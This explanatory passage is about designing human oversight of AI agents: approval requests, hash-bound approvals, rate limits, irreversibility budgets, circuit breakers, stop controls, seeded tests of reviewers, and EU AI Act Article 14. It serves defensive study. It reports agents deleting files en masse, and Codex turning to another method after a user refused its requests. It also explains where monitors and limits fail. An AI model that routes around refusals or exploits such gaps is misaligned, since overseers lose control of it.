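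Plain wording isn't enough either, because it doesn't remind reviewers what they originally asked for. In Yan's experiment, every request described the action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. About a third of the people who had to approve every action still let the assistant read recent bank transactions, though some may have been happy to allow it.

### One deletion request, rewritten

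Suppose a former client, Harlow Ltd, has asked the company to erase its files. The file-store agent requests permission to run this command:

`find /store -iname "*harlow*" -exec rm -rf {} +`

It finds every file and folder with "harlow" in its name and permanently deletes them, along with everything inside the folders. The employee knows about the client's request and recognises the name, so approving the command seems reasonable. But the company's office is on Harlow Road, and the command would also delete the lease. A better request would look like this:

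| Part | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permanently delete 46 files in three folders |
| Exact targets | Clients/Harlow Ltd (31 files), Invoices/Harlow Ltd (14 files), Property/Harlow Road lease (1 file), with a link to the full list |
| Preview | No Harlow Ltd files will remain. The company will also lose its only copy of the office lease, which someone opened last Tuesday. |
| Undo | Impossible after deletion |
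| Original instruction | "Erase everything we hold for Harlow Ltd" |
| Agent's reason | These names match the client's name |
| Safer alternatives | Delete only the two Harlow Ltd folders, or choose files from the list |
| If nobody answers | The request closes at 15:30 and the files stay |

Software should fill in the targets and the preview by running the search without the deletion. If the agent wrote them, it could repeat its own mistake and describe all 46 files as belonging to the client. Only the reason has to come from the agent, and the request labels it as the agent's. Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes shows the reviewer who made the request, the reason, the exact arguments (the details the agent fills in) and a list of the changes from a trial run. A script that makes its own decisions as it runs is harder to preview, so it's safer to run it in a staging area and list what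 it changed.

Software that uses the number of targets to decide which actions need approval can misjudge the risk. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) raises an action's risk by one level if it affects more than ten items and by another if nobody can undo it, but lowers the risk by one level if the action affects a single item. Permanently deleting one file therefore gets no net increase, and it could run without approval unless the tool already has a high risk rating or always requires approval. For this company, losing the one lease would be worse than losing the other 45 files, which it wants to erase anyway, so a low count should never cancel out the increase for an action that nobody can undo.

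### What an approval covers

The employee's approval should allow this deletion once and nothing else. In Podala Narasimha's design, the software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the tool and its arguments, and stores it with the approval. The call runs only if its hash matches the stored one. If the agent changes the folder after the employee has agreed, the hash changes and the agent has to ask again. The approval also expires, so the agent can't keep it to use later.

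A matching command can still do something the employee never approved. If a colleague saves a file called "Harlow Road insurance" after the approval, the `find` command will delete that file too, even though the command's text and hash haven't changed. To prevent this, the software should replace the search pattern with the list of 46 files and record the version of each one. Immediately before deleting them, it should check that the list and versions still match. If someone has edited or replaced a file, the approval lapses, and the employee gets a new request with the difference marked.

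Expiry helps with changes that software can't detect, such as a client withdrawing its request by phone. The approval request may have to stay open all afternoon until the employee is free, but the approval can expire very soon after the employee grants it. The file-store agent acts every three seconds, so it hardly needs more than a minute to use an approval.

### Waiting, silence and refusal

As with a batch, the agent can keep working while the request is open. In Pan and Hou's design, the software notifies the agent when someone answers and, if the answer is no, passes on the reviewer's reason. The agent could go on sorting the marketing folders, but it must not write to Harlow Ltd to confirm that the files are gone. The company's software therefore has to record which actions depend on the deletion and hold those actions too.

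YoloFS, by contrast, may have to request approval while a command is already running. It pauses the part that tried to open the file and denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

Silence should also mean refusal when the agent wants to do something irreversible. An employee who doesn't answer may be at lunch or may never have received the notification. A mistaken refusal usually causes some delay, since the agent can ask again, while a mistaken approval could lose the company its lease. The agent should still be able to tell an unanswered request from an explicit refusal, so it doesn't conclude that the employee considered the deletion and rejected it.

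Yan suggests letting reversible actions go ahead after a short countdown, with the option to cancel them beforehand or undo them later. This is reasonable if the undo window is longer than the employee is likely to be away. It would be a bad rule for irreversible actions, even urgent ones.

Even an explicit "no" can be ambiguous. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. Codex eventually stopped asking and used another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to try another method, but this depends on why they refused. The employee who refuses the `find` command may think it is too broad and welcome a narrower one, or may object to any command that deletes the lease.

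The researchers recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. YoloFS can enforce the second choice for files, because its rules apply to a file or folder whichever command the agent uses. A rule that makes the lease read-only would stop `find`, a Python script or any other program from deleting it through that filesystem.

### When permitted steps add up

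An approval request can describe one action accurately without showing what several actions do together. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the request to send a file to the auditor looked harmless because it didn't show that the file contained raw invoice rows instead of summary totals.

Their system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, records the agent's calls and keeps track of the sources behind each file. If the agent reads files z₁ to zₖ and then writes a new file z′, the new file inherits all their sources:

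L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources behind file z. Even a legitimate summary has the raw invoices among its sources, so the system must also consider how the agent produced the file. It compares the combined effect with the user's instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

The reviewer doesn't see this verdict. The request quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and explains that the attachment contains material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that explanation, which matters because a confident summary could be wrong and the researchers have not yet tested whether people would notice.

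Their study of 80 volunteers also included a version of the request that added only the exact arguments, and it measured how many safe actions people approved and how long they took:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Original instruction and a log in time order added | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
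| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

After adjustment, people who saw the consequence version approved unsafe actions 7.9 percentage points less often than those who saw the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with either version. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

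The researchers tested the monitoring software separately on 120 violations. It detected 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69, but only 16 when the researchers removed its running record of those steps. It detected 51 when parts of the agent's activity were missing from the log.

The software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small open-weight models, this reduced the number of attacked runs with violations from 110 to 13 out of 240. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the models completed from 214 to 206 out of 240. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

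Half the actions in the study with volunteers were unsafe, compared with one in 60 of the file-store agent's deletions. The agent requests 80 permanent deletions a week, of which about 1.3 are wrong. At the study's approval rates, the employee would stop about 0.6 of the wrong ones with short descriptions and 1.0 with the consequence version. Both figures are probably too high, because people miss more dangers when dangers are rare. The consequence version would also raise the number of harmless deletions refused from about seven a week to eleven. The company can accept four more refusals a week if each one only requires the agent to answer a question and ask again.

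## Limiting the speed and number of actions

The employee will sometimes approve the wrong deletion even when the approval request is good, and most of the agent's deletions run without any request. The damage then depends on how many files the agent deletes before someone stops it. A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent may take in a given time. This limits the harm the agent can do before a person reacts, though it doesn't help anyone recognise a bad action.

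The burst is the number of actions the agent may take at once after a quiet period, and the rate is how many more it may take per minute after that. In the worst case, a fault appears when the whole burst is available and every action does harm. This gives a simple rule:

worst-case loss = burst + rate × time to notice and stop

The time needed to stop an agent runs from its first wrong action until it can no longer act. This includes noticing that something is wrong, deciding to intervene and reaching the control, which for Summer Yue meant running to another computer.

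Without a limit, an agent works as fast as the computer allows. At the speed reported in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, the Claude Code script would have deleted about 14,000 files even if a developer had stopped it after 30 seconds. A limit of one file a second would have reduced that to about 30.

Rate limits help most when one fault, such as a bad rule for recognising duplicates, affects many actions. They do little about isolated mistakes, such as the roughly one in 60 deletions that the file-store agent gets wrong, because slowing the agent down only delays them.

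### The token bucket

Software often enforces a rate limit with a token bucket, a counter that refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each action spends a token. If none is left, the action waits for the next one, or the software refuses it. The maximum is the burst, and the refill rate is the long-run limit:

tokens now = the smaller of the maximum and (tokens at last check + refill rate × time since then)

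A plain hourly quota does not prevent rapid bursts of actions. An agent with a quota of 72 deletions per clock hour could make all 72 in one minute. It could also use one hour's quota at 9:59 and the next at 10:00, making 144 deletions in about two minutes.

Suppose the company can tolerate ten wrongly deleted files, the employee needs five minutes to notice and stop a fault, and the bucket holds four tokens. Then 10 = 4 + rate × 5, so the agent may make 1.2 deletions a minute, or 72 an hour. It needs only 60 an hour, so it can keep up on average, but some deletions will have to wait. If it spends most of an hour comparing copies and then tries to delete 60 files at once, four go immediately and the last goes about 47 minutes later.

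The reaction time largely determines how fast the agent can work:

| Time to notice and stop | Highest safe rate | Enough for 60 deletions an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 180 an hour | Yes |
| 5 minutes | 72 an hour | Yes |
| 10 minutes | 36 an hour | No |
| 35 minutes | 10 an hour | No |

The last row is closer to the current arrangement. The employee reviews recoverable deletions every half hour, so a fault could run for 30 minutes before anyone looked and take another five to stop. At 72 deletions an hour, that could mean 46 deleted files. The five-minute figure is realistic only if an alert prompts the employee to check the agent sooner.

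A rate limit also gives people time to withdraw an approval. If the company required approval for each batch of 29 deletions, an agent with no rate limit, taking one action every three seconds, would finish an approved batch in about a minute and a half. With the limit, the agent would delete four files immediately and the other 25 over the next 21 minutes. An employee who withdrew the approval after five minutes could still save 19 of them.

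### Caps and irreversibility budgets

Under a rate limit alone, the total number of actions can keep growing for as long as the agent runs. If someone leaves the file-store agent running from Friday evening until Monday morning, it could delete more than 4,600 files (64 hours at 72 deletions an hour). A cap limits the total. If the employee had to renew an allowance of 500 deletions each working morning, the agent would have only about 20 left for the weekend after a normal Friday.

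Podala Narasimha caps each agent and session on tool calls, spending, the amount of text the model processes, and the number of changes in a given period. A spending cap is useful because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without damaging any files.

A ceiling on each action is no substitute for a cap. An agent that may spend up to €100 per order can spend €50,000 in 500 orders without breaking the rule. Permissions for small irreversible actions add up in the same way, and Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes an irreversibility budget to limit them. Each tool call a gets a score ι(a) between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to reverse, and the software keeps a running total:

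I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

When the total reaches the budget, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. The agent must also present its planned calls with a forecast of how much of the budget they will use.

For the file store, a permanent deletion might score 0.5 and an email to someone outside the company 0.25, with a budget of 10 a day. A normal day's 16 permanent deletions would use 8. If the agent then tried to email 40 clients, it would have to stop after eight, even if each email looked harmless.

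Sahoo's version has three weaknesses. It pauses the agent only after the total reaches the budget, so an agent at 9.9 could still take an action that scores 1. Checking the total before each action would prevent this. Because no score can exceed 1, deleting the company's whole database would use only a tenth of the budget. The sum also treats harms as independent, but deleting one of two copies of a contract does no harm unless the other is deleted too. The budget therefore must be combined with approval for the most dangerous actions.

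Sahoo designed the budget for military agents and illustrates it with an invented drone mission, so nobody yet knows how well people would assign the scores in practice. The employee could also undermine the budget by renewing it without looking at what the agent has done.

### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause, often called a circuit breaker, stops an agent when its activity suggests a fault, even if the agent is still within its limits. In Podala Narasimha's design, the software hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same thing, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. Separate monitoring raises an alert if an agent starts using new kinds of action, working in new areas or making calls at an abnormal rate. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row.

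In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a database the program depends on. Each restart is a reasonable repair on its own, but together they make the outage worse. A limit on changes to any single program would end the loop after a few attempts. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

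Software can pause an agent much faster than a person can. If it recognised a fault and stopped the file-store agent within 30 seconds, the agent could delete only the four files in its burst. But software can recognise only the faults that someone thought to look for, so the company should still base its rate limit on the employee's reaction time.

The threshold for a pause should also take into account the agent's usual error rate. Suppose the software pauses the agent whenever the employee finds at least two wrong deletions in a batch of 29. At the usual error rate, about 8% of batches contain two or more, so with 16 batches a day the agent would stop about 1.3 times a day without any new fault. A threshold of three would reduce this to about once a week. These figures assume that the employee finds every wrong deletion. Because the employee opens only some of the files, there would be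 fewer false alarms, but real faults would take longer to trigger a pause.

The reviewer's absence is another good reason to pause. In Sahoo's framework, an agent regularly sends its operator a summary of its state. If the operator doesn't confirm it, the agent may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. The file-store software could similarly stop all deletions when the employee misses a half-hourly batch, since an alert doesn't shorten the reaction time if the employee is away.

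### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of an automated trading system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, describes the failure in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The software was not an AI agent, but it acted too fast for its human supervisors to keep up, as an AI agent can.

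The program, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the market. When Knight installed new code on its eight servers, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code for counting completed trades and stopping the function. A setting in the new orders switched the old function back on, and because that code had been moved, the function kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete.

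Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account. Knight hadn't connected that account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop trading. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed the limit in less than a second.

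Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so it relied entirely on people to spot problems. It didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate.

The staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run the old function too. According to the SEC, the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

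Knight had a control that kept each order's price within 9.5% of the best price on the market. It didn't apply to these 212 orders, and even if it had, it could not have limited how many trades the router made. The router needed a limit on its total trades and a check that compared the orders leaving it with those coming in.

### The rule on limits before trading

US law already required brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have such limits. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, and it appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). A broker's controls must reject any order that would push the broker or a customer past a preset total. They must also reject orders that are too large, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits and review how well the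 controls work at least once a year.

SEC staff write in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker must use automated controls if any electronic system is involved in making a trade, because errors in automated trading can compound rapidly. Manual controls are enough only for an order that people handle entirely by hand. The staff also expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular threshold and how it limits the broker's exposure.

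For an agent, the equivalent is a limit that software checks before each action and that the agent can't change. The company should likewise be able to explain why it tolerates losing ten files but not fifty.

The rule alone was not enough, since it had applied in full for eight months when Knight's router failed. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. It found that Knight, in its reviews, had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

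The comparison is also imperfect. Every stock order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up a broker's exposure in dollars. It can't do that for files, which have no dollar value.

### What gets past a limit

A rate limit does not prevent damage that takes only one action. Even a limit of one call a day would have allowed the PocketOS deletion that Live Science reported, or the script in the Claude Code case.

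As with batches, counting affected items instead of calls fixes part of this problem. If deleting each file uses one token, a command that deletes 46 files needs 46 tokens, and a bucket that holds four can never supply enough. The software then has to split the command or send it to a person. It also has to count the files as the command deletes them, just as Knight needed to count the orders leaving its router. But a count doesn't help when one item, such as a live database, is worth more than all the others, so actions on such items need individual approval or a ban.

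A limit on the number of actions doesn't catch harm that builds up slowly. If the file-store agent's mistakes rose from one an hour to six, it would still make 60 deletions an hour, so none of the counters would change. The company would have 48 wrongly deleted files a day instead of eight. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) makes a similar point about trading rules, which restrict what a system may do but don't show whether its decisions have drifted from those the firm tested. To detect this, the company has to audit the deletions themselves within the undo window.

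When each agent has its own allowance, the possible loss grows with the number of agents. If five agents worked in the file store, each with its own bucket, they could delete 20 files immediately and another 30 over the next five minutes, five times the loss the company had accepted. An agent that can start other agents could multiply its allowance without anyone noticing.

The remedy is to set a single limit on the file store that all agents share. In Sahoo's drone example, each of eight agents has a budget of 5, but the group may use only 25 in total. Brokers face the same problem when they trade through several systems. *Market Access Controls*, from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes firms setting small limits that add up to a reasonable total, or calculating total usage across accounts and systems before each trade.

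Adding up all the agents' usage against one shared limit suits the file store better than dividing the limit among them. Dividing a burst of four tokens among five agents would leave each with less than one, so none could ever delete a file. But one runaway agent could use up every token in a shared bucket and leave the others waiting, so each agent also needs its own lower limit.

The software must also decide on requests to the shared bucket one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could check it simultaneously, both find one token left, and both delete a file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and past actions to block forbidden combinations. Its guarantee also assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

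Five agents might need to make 300 deletions an hour, but their shared allowance permits only 72. Raising it to 300 without risking a larger loss would require someone to notice a fault and stop all five agents within 72 seconds. The company would probably have to accept slower work.

Limits can also delay urgent repairs. If a bad rule deleted 300 files and restoring each one used a token, the repair would take more than four hours. Restoring files should have a separate, higher limit. Some limit is still necessary because a careless restoration can overwrite newer work.

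For other emergencies, a person can raise the limit temporarily. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists a similar process among effective practices for brokers. Staff request, approve, review and document a temporary increase, then return the limit to its original level. The software should restore the old limit automatically, since people may forget once the emergency is over.

### A stop control that works

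The loss formula assumes that the agent stops when someone tells it to. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that withdraws the agent's credentials, shuts down its program, cuts its network access and ends its sessions with the gateway, the software that checks its calls. When every call has to pass through that gateway, withdrawing the credentials is enough, even if the program keeps running. The company has to withdraw every credential the agent could have reached, including any it was never supposed to use, like the token at PocketOS.

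The control must also stop work the agent has already started. Shutting down the model may not stop a deletion script running as a separate program. The software should also cancel queued actions and unused approvals, or the deletions may resume when someone restarts the agent.

A sudden stop can do damage, for example if the agent has moved half of a folder or is partway through changing a live database. The control should therefore record which actions finished, which didn't and which have an unknown outcome. For the file store, tidying up after an unnecessary stop takes a few minutes, so the employee should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. If an agent runs a service that customers depend on, the company needs to work out beforehand which operations are safe to interrupt.

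The employee needs to be able to use the control from anywhere, including from a phone, without asking a manager. They also need written conditions for using it, such as three unexplained deletions in one folder. Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

A rehearsal shows whether the company's assumed reaction time is realistic. Someone can start a harmless fault in a folder of dummy files without warning the employee, then measure the time until the last deletion. If that takes eight minutes instead of five, the safe rate falls from 72 deletions an hour to 45, which is less than the agent needs. The company would then have to improve its alerts, slow the agent down or accept a possible loss of 12 files instead of ten.

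## Testing whether reviewers catch bad actions

A rehearsal with dummy files shows how quickly the employee can stop an agent. To measure how often they refuse dangerous requests, the company can run a seeded test, in which it mixes harmless imitations of such requests with real ones and records the employee's answers. Anthropic's study of 1,053 hired testers used this method, but its result may not apply to this company's employee.

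Without such a test, careful review and routine clicking look much the same, because most requests deserve approval.

### Running a seeded test

The company first needs realistic test requests with a fault in them, ideally based on mistakes its agent has made or nearly made. For the file store, a request might propose permanently deleting the files of a former client, Merrow Ltd, but include a current contract with Merrow Foods in the list. A colleague should try each request first, with plenty of time. If the colleague can't find the fault, the request isn't a fair test of reviewers.

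*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, also suggests using cases from past work. People first have to judge these cases without time pressure, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. The company then compares their judgements with what reviewers caught at their normal workload. This uses real mistakes, but it takes a lot of work, because people would have to judge 1,200 of the file store's past deletions to find about 20 wrong ones.

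The second step is to make sure that approving the request deletes nothing. Separate testing software should create the request, and the approval should go back to that software, not to the service that deletes files. The folder in the request should contain only copies, in case an approval reaches that service anyway. Before the first test, someone should approve a seeded request and check that the files are still there.

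The human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes, but restricts it to test environments because it could cause a real error in live work. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes the wrong dose to a doctor. The caution makes sense there, since software can't take back a false recommendation once the doctor has acted on it. At an approval gate, however, software can still block a bad action after the reviewer approves it. Reviewers who know they are in a test environment will probably be more careful than usual, so a company that can block the action safely will learn more from live tests.

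The timing of tests should be random. If the employee gets exactly one test a day, they can relax once it has come. Instead, after each real request for a permanent deletion, the software could have a 1 in 16 chance of sending a test. With 16 such requests a day, the employee would get one test a day on average, but about a third of days would have none and some would have several. Tests could also come at any point in the shift, and would come more often in busy periods, when the employee is most likely to hurry.

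For each test, the software records the answer, the time taken, the time of day, the queue length and whether the employee opened the files. It should count unanswered requests separately, because the gate would have blocked those deletions without the employee catching them. The employee should also give a reason for each refusal, because someone who refuses the Merrow request over a misspelled folder name hasn't noticed the contract.

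### How much a perfect score proves

If a reviewer's true catch rate is c and the tests are independent, the chance of catching all n of them is cⁿ. The lower 95% bound is the catch rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

cⁿ = 0.05, so c = 0.05^(1/n)

| Tests, all caught | Lower 95% bound on the catch rate | Time needed at five tests a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 1 week |
| 20 | 86% | 4 weeks |
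| 59 | 95% | 12 weeks |
| 299 | 99% | 60 weeks |

A reviewer with a true catch rate below 86% would have less than a 5% chance of catching 20 out of 20 bad actions in a test. If the reviewer catches 19 out of 20, that threshold falls to 78%. A reviewer who misses one would have to catch 92 out of 93 to show a catch rate of at least 95%.

Exposing a poor reviewer takes far fewer tests. Someone who catches 17% of dangerous requests, like the fresher testers in Anthropic's study, has about a one in 200 chance of catching the first three.

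The company should set the number of tests in advance. If it restarts the count after every miss and stops at the first perfect run of 20, a mediocre reviewer will eventually pass. The bound applies only to the kinds of request in the test. An employee who refused 59 requests with wrongly matched client names might still miss a command that follows links into live folders.

Comparing times of day takes even longer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% early in a shift to 5% late in it, the company would need about 100 tests in each period, which would take 40 weeks at five tests a week. It could reach that number sooner by pooling several reviewers' results, but the average can look good even when one reviewer catches nothing.

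### Side effects of testing

With five tests a week, the employee would see five fake dangerous requests and only about 1.3 real ones. Counting the tests, the share of dangerous requests would rise from 1.7% to about 7.5%. In the signal-detection model described earlier, with d′ at 2, that change alone would raise the catch rate from 15% to 40%. The company would measure 40%, but the rate would fall again if the tests stopped.

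While the tests continue, reviewers should also catch more of the real mistakes, which is a reason to make testing a permanent part of the job. A company that tests for only one month a year will measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers achieve the rest of the year, when the tests will give it little protection.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests from clues such as a folder created the day before or a story they have seen already. The company should use each story only once and have several people write new ones. It should also compare the test results with later audits. If reviewers catch 90% of the tests but audits keep finding mistakes they approved, the tests are probably too easy or too obvious.

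A reviewer who suspects a test might also refuse the request and carry on, even though a real request of that kind would be a reason to stop the agent. Reviewers therefore need to treat every dangerous request as real until the software tells them it was a test. The software should tell them as soon as they finish responding, or they may waste time warning colleagues about a contract that was never at risk.

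Secret tests can make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to trick them. The employer should tell them beforehand that tests will occur, but not when, and explain each result afterwards. It should use missed bad actions to improve the requests, the training or the workload. Punishing reviewers for misses gives them a reason to refuse anything doubtful or to spend their time looking for tests.

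### Measures from everyday work

Seeded tests are too infrequent to reveal a problem on the day it starts, so the company also needs measures it can follow continuously. Each can look healthy while reviewing gets worse:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | More work than the reviewers can handle | It falls when a user grants a broad permission and dangerous actions no longer need approval |
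| Time spent on each request | Answers too quick for anyone to have read the request | A request left open during a phone call looks like careful reading |
| Age of the oldest request | A reviewer who is falling behind | Approving everything at once keeps the queue short |
| Refusals | A change in the agent or in the reviewer | A reliable agent and an inattentive reviewer both lead to few refusals |
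| Reversals after approval | Mistakes that the reviewer let through | Nobody reverses a mistake they haven't noticed, and nobody can reverse a permanent deletion |
| False alarms | Unclear requests or an overcautious reviewer | Someone who never refuses anything has none |

Review time is more informative when combined with what each request would do and how many requests are waiting. If a reviewer spends four seconds on a request to delete one draft and four seconds on a request to delete 46 client files, they are probably not reading either request. If their review time falls as the queue grows, they are probably hurrying.

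The company also has to consider the catch rate together with the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who refused every request would catch every test. A reviewer who refused half of all requests at random would catch about half of the tests, but would also refuse about 39 harmless deletions a week.

None of these measures should become a target. An employee who must spend at least 30 seconds on each request can comply by waiting that long before clicking.

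*Risks and Controls* also proposes asking reviewers to reconstruct finished work. They explain what happened and why, what evidence they used, and where someone could have intervened. The company then scores their accuracy, how long they took to understand the case and how confident they were. An employee who can't explain most of last week's approvals, even with the log in front of them, probably approved the requests without reading them.

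In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that an approval button is not evidence of oversight. They propose measuring whether reviewers detect problems, how well and how quickly reviewers intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers. Seeded tests mainly measure detection and intervention time, and rehearsing the stop control covers some of the rest.

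### Setting a maximum review load

*Risks and Controls* proposes limiting each reviewer's load over a fixed period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. A single limit would treat permanently deleting a file and renaming one as equal work. The framework gives no figures, so the company has to find its own.

The employee now spends about 18 minutes of each hour on reviews, eight on the two batches and ten on the two permanent deletions. The drone studies suggest that people should be busy no more than 70% of the time, which would limit reviews to 42 minutes an hour. The company could therefore allow two batches and six permanent deletions an hour, which would take 38 minutes.

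Suppose a second agent starts on the client archives and requests eight more permanent deletions an hour. The reviews would now take 58 minutes. The framework's three responses would work like this:

- Slow the agents down until they request no more than six permanent deletions an hour between them. Delaying only the requests would not be enough, because four more would join the queue every hour.
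- Pause the less important agent, in this case probably the one in the archives, and run it when the other has finished.
- Add a second reviewer, which cuts the load to 29 minutes each. This person needs the same training and access, so the company has to prepare them before the rush.

Tidying is rarely urgent, so slowing the agents costs the least here. A company whose agents handle customer payments might have to pay for the second reviewer. Either way, software should apply the limit automatically. *Risks and Controls* warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before a failure gets through, and an overloaded employee may be slow to say so.

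The 70% figure is only a starting point. If, at 38 minutes an hour, the employee's catch rate drops or their reviews get much shorter, the company should lower the limit. It should not raise the limit just because the queue is empty.

### What reviewers need from their employer

A reviewer who can only say yes or no has little control over an agent that is already misbehaving. *Risks and Controls* proposes letting reviewers stop an agent, pause its work, withdraw its access to tools, roll back staged changes and switch to manual operation. Zhu and Cai add that people need to be able to inspect the evidence and change a plan. If a request arrives after the agent has done something irreversible, they call it notification rather than control.

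The employee must also be free to use these powers. If a manager complains whenever the agent stands idle, the employee will learn to approve doubtful requests, regardless of the written policy. The company should promise not to penalise reasonable delays or mistaken stops. A needless stop delays work on the file store by only a few minutes, so this promise is easy to keep.

AESIA recommends training everyone who works with a high-risk system and assessing what they have learned, especially when a new version arrives. For the file store, the training should cover the interface and the agent's past mistakes, and include practice in restoring files.

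When the employee takes a break, another trained reviewer can take over, or the agent can stop requesting deletions until the employee returns. If requests pile up instead, the employee will hurry to catch up afterwards. Because review takes 18 minutes an hour, regular breaks cost the company almost nothing.

*Risks and Controls* proposes leaving some of the work to people, as Mitchell and colleagues do. For example, the employee might tidy one folder a week without the agent.

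### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

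- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of their own possible automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

People can be aware of automation bias without resisting it, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, knowing of past incidents was not associated with closer review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard the awareness duty is to enforce. They also argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and context, which can cause the bias. A provider can print a warning in the manual, but the company using the system decides how many requests each reviewer gets. Article 26(2) requires that company to assign oversight to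 people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* divides these into stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Classification depends on a system's purpose and field. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change it under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

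Article 14 would therefore probably cover an agent that ranked job applicants but not one that tidied files, even if the second agent could permanently delete every file the company owns.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these rules from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for the stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

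Article 14 sets no maximum number of decisions an hour, no minimum time for each, no deadline for stopping a system and no catch rate. It also doesn't require seeded tests. Its only number concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

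AESIA's non-binding guide says that a person often can't intervene in every action because there are too many. But for high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each one, even at high volume. At the file-store agent's speed, that would take at least 11 full-time reviewers, and the guide doesn't explain how to keep them attentive.

More detail may come from the guidelines on applying Article 14 that the Omnibus provides for, or from a European standard on human oversight. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only classification, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The draft standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for comment until October 7. Unless the Article 14 guidelines or the standard set limits, each company will have to justify its own, and a record of seeded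 tests would support its case better than a log of approvals.
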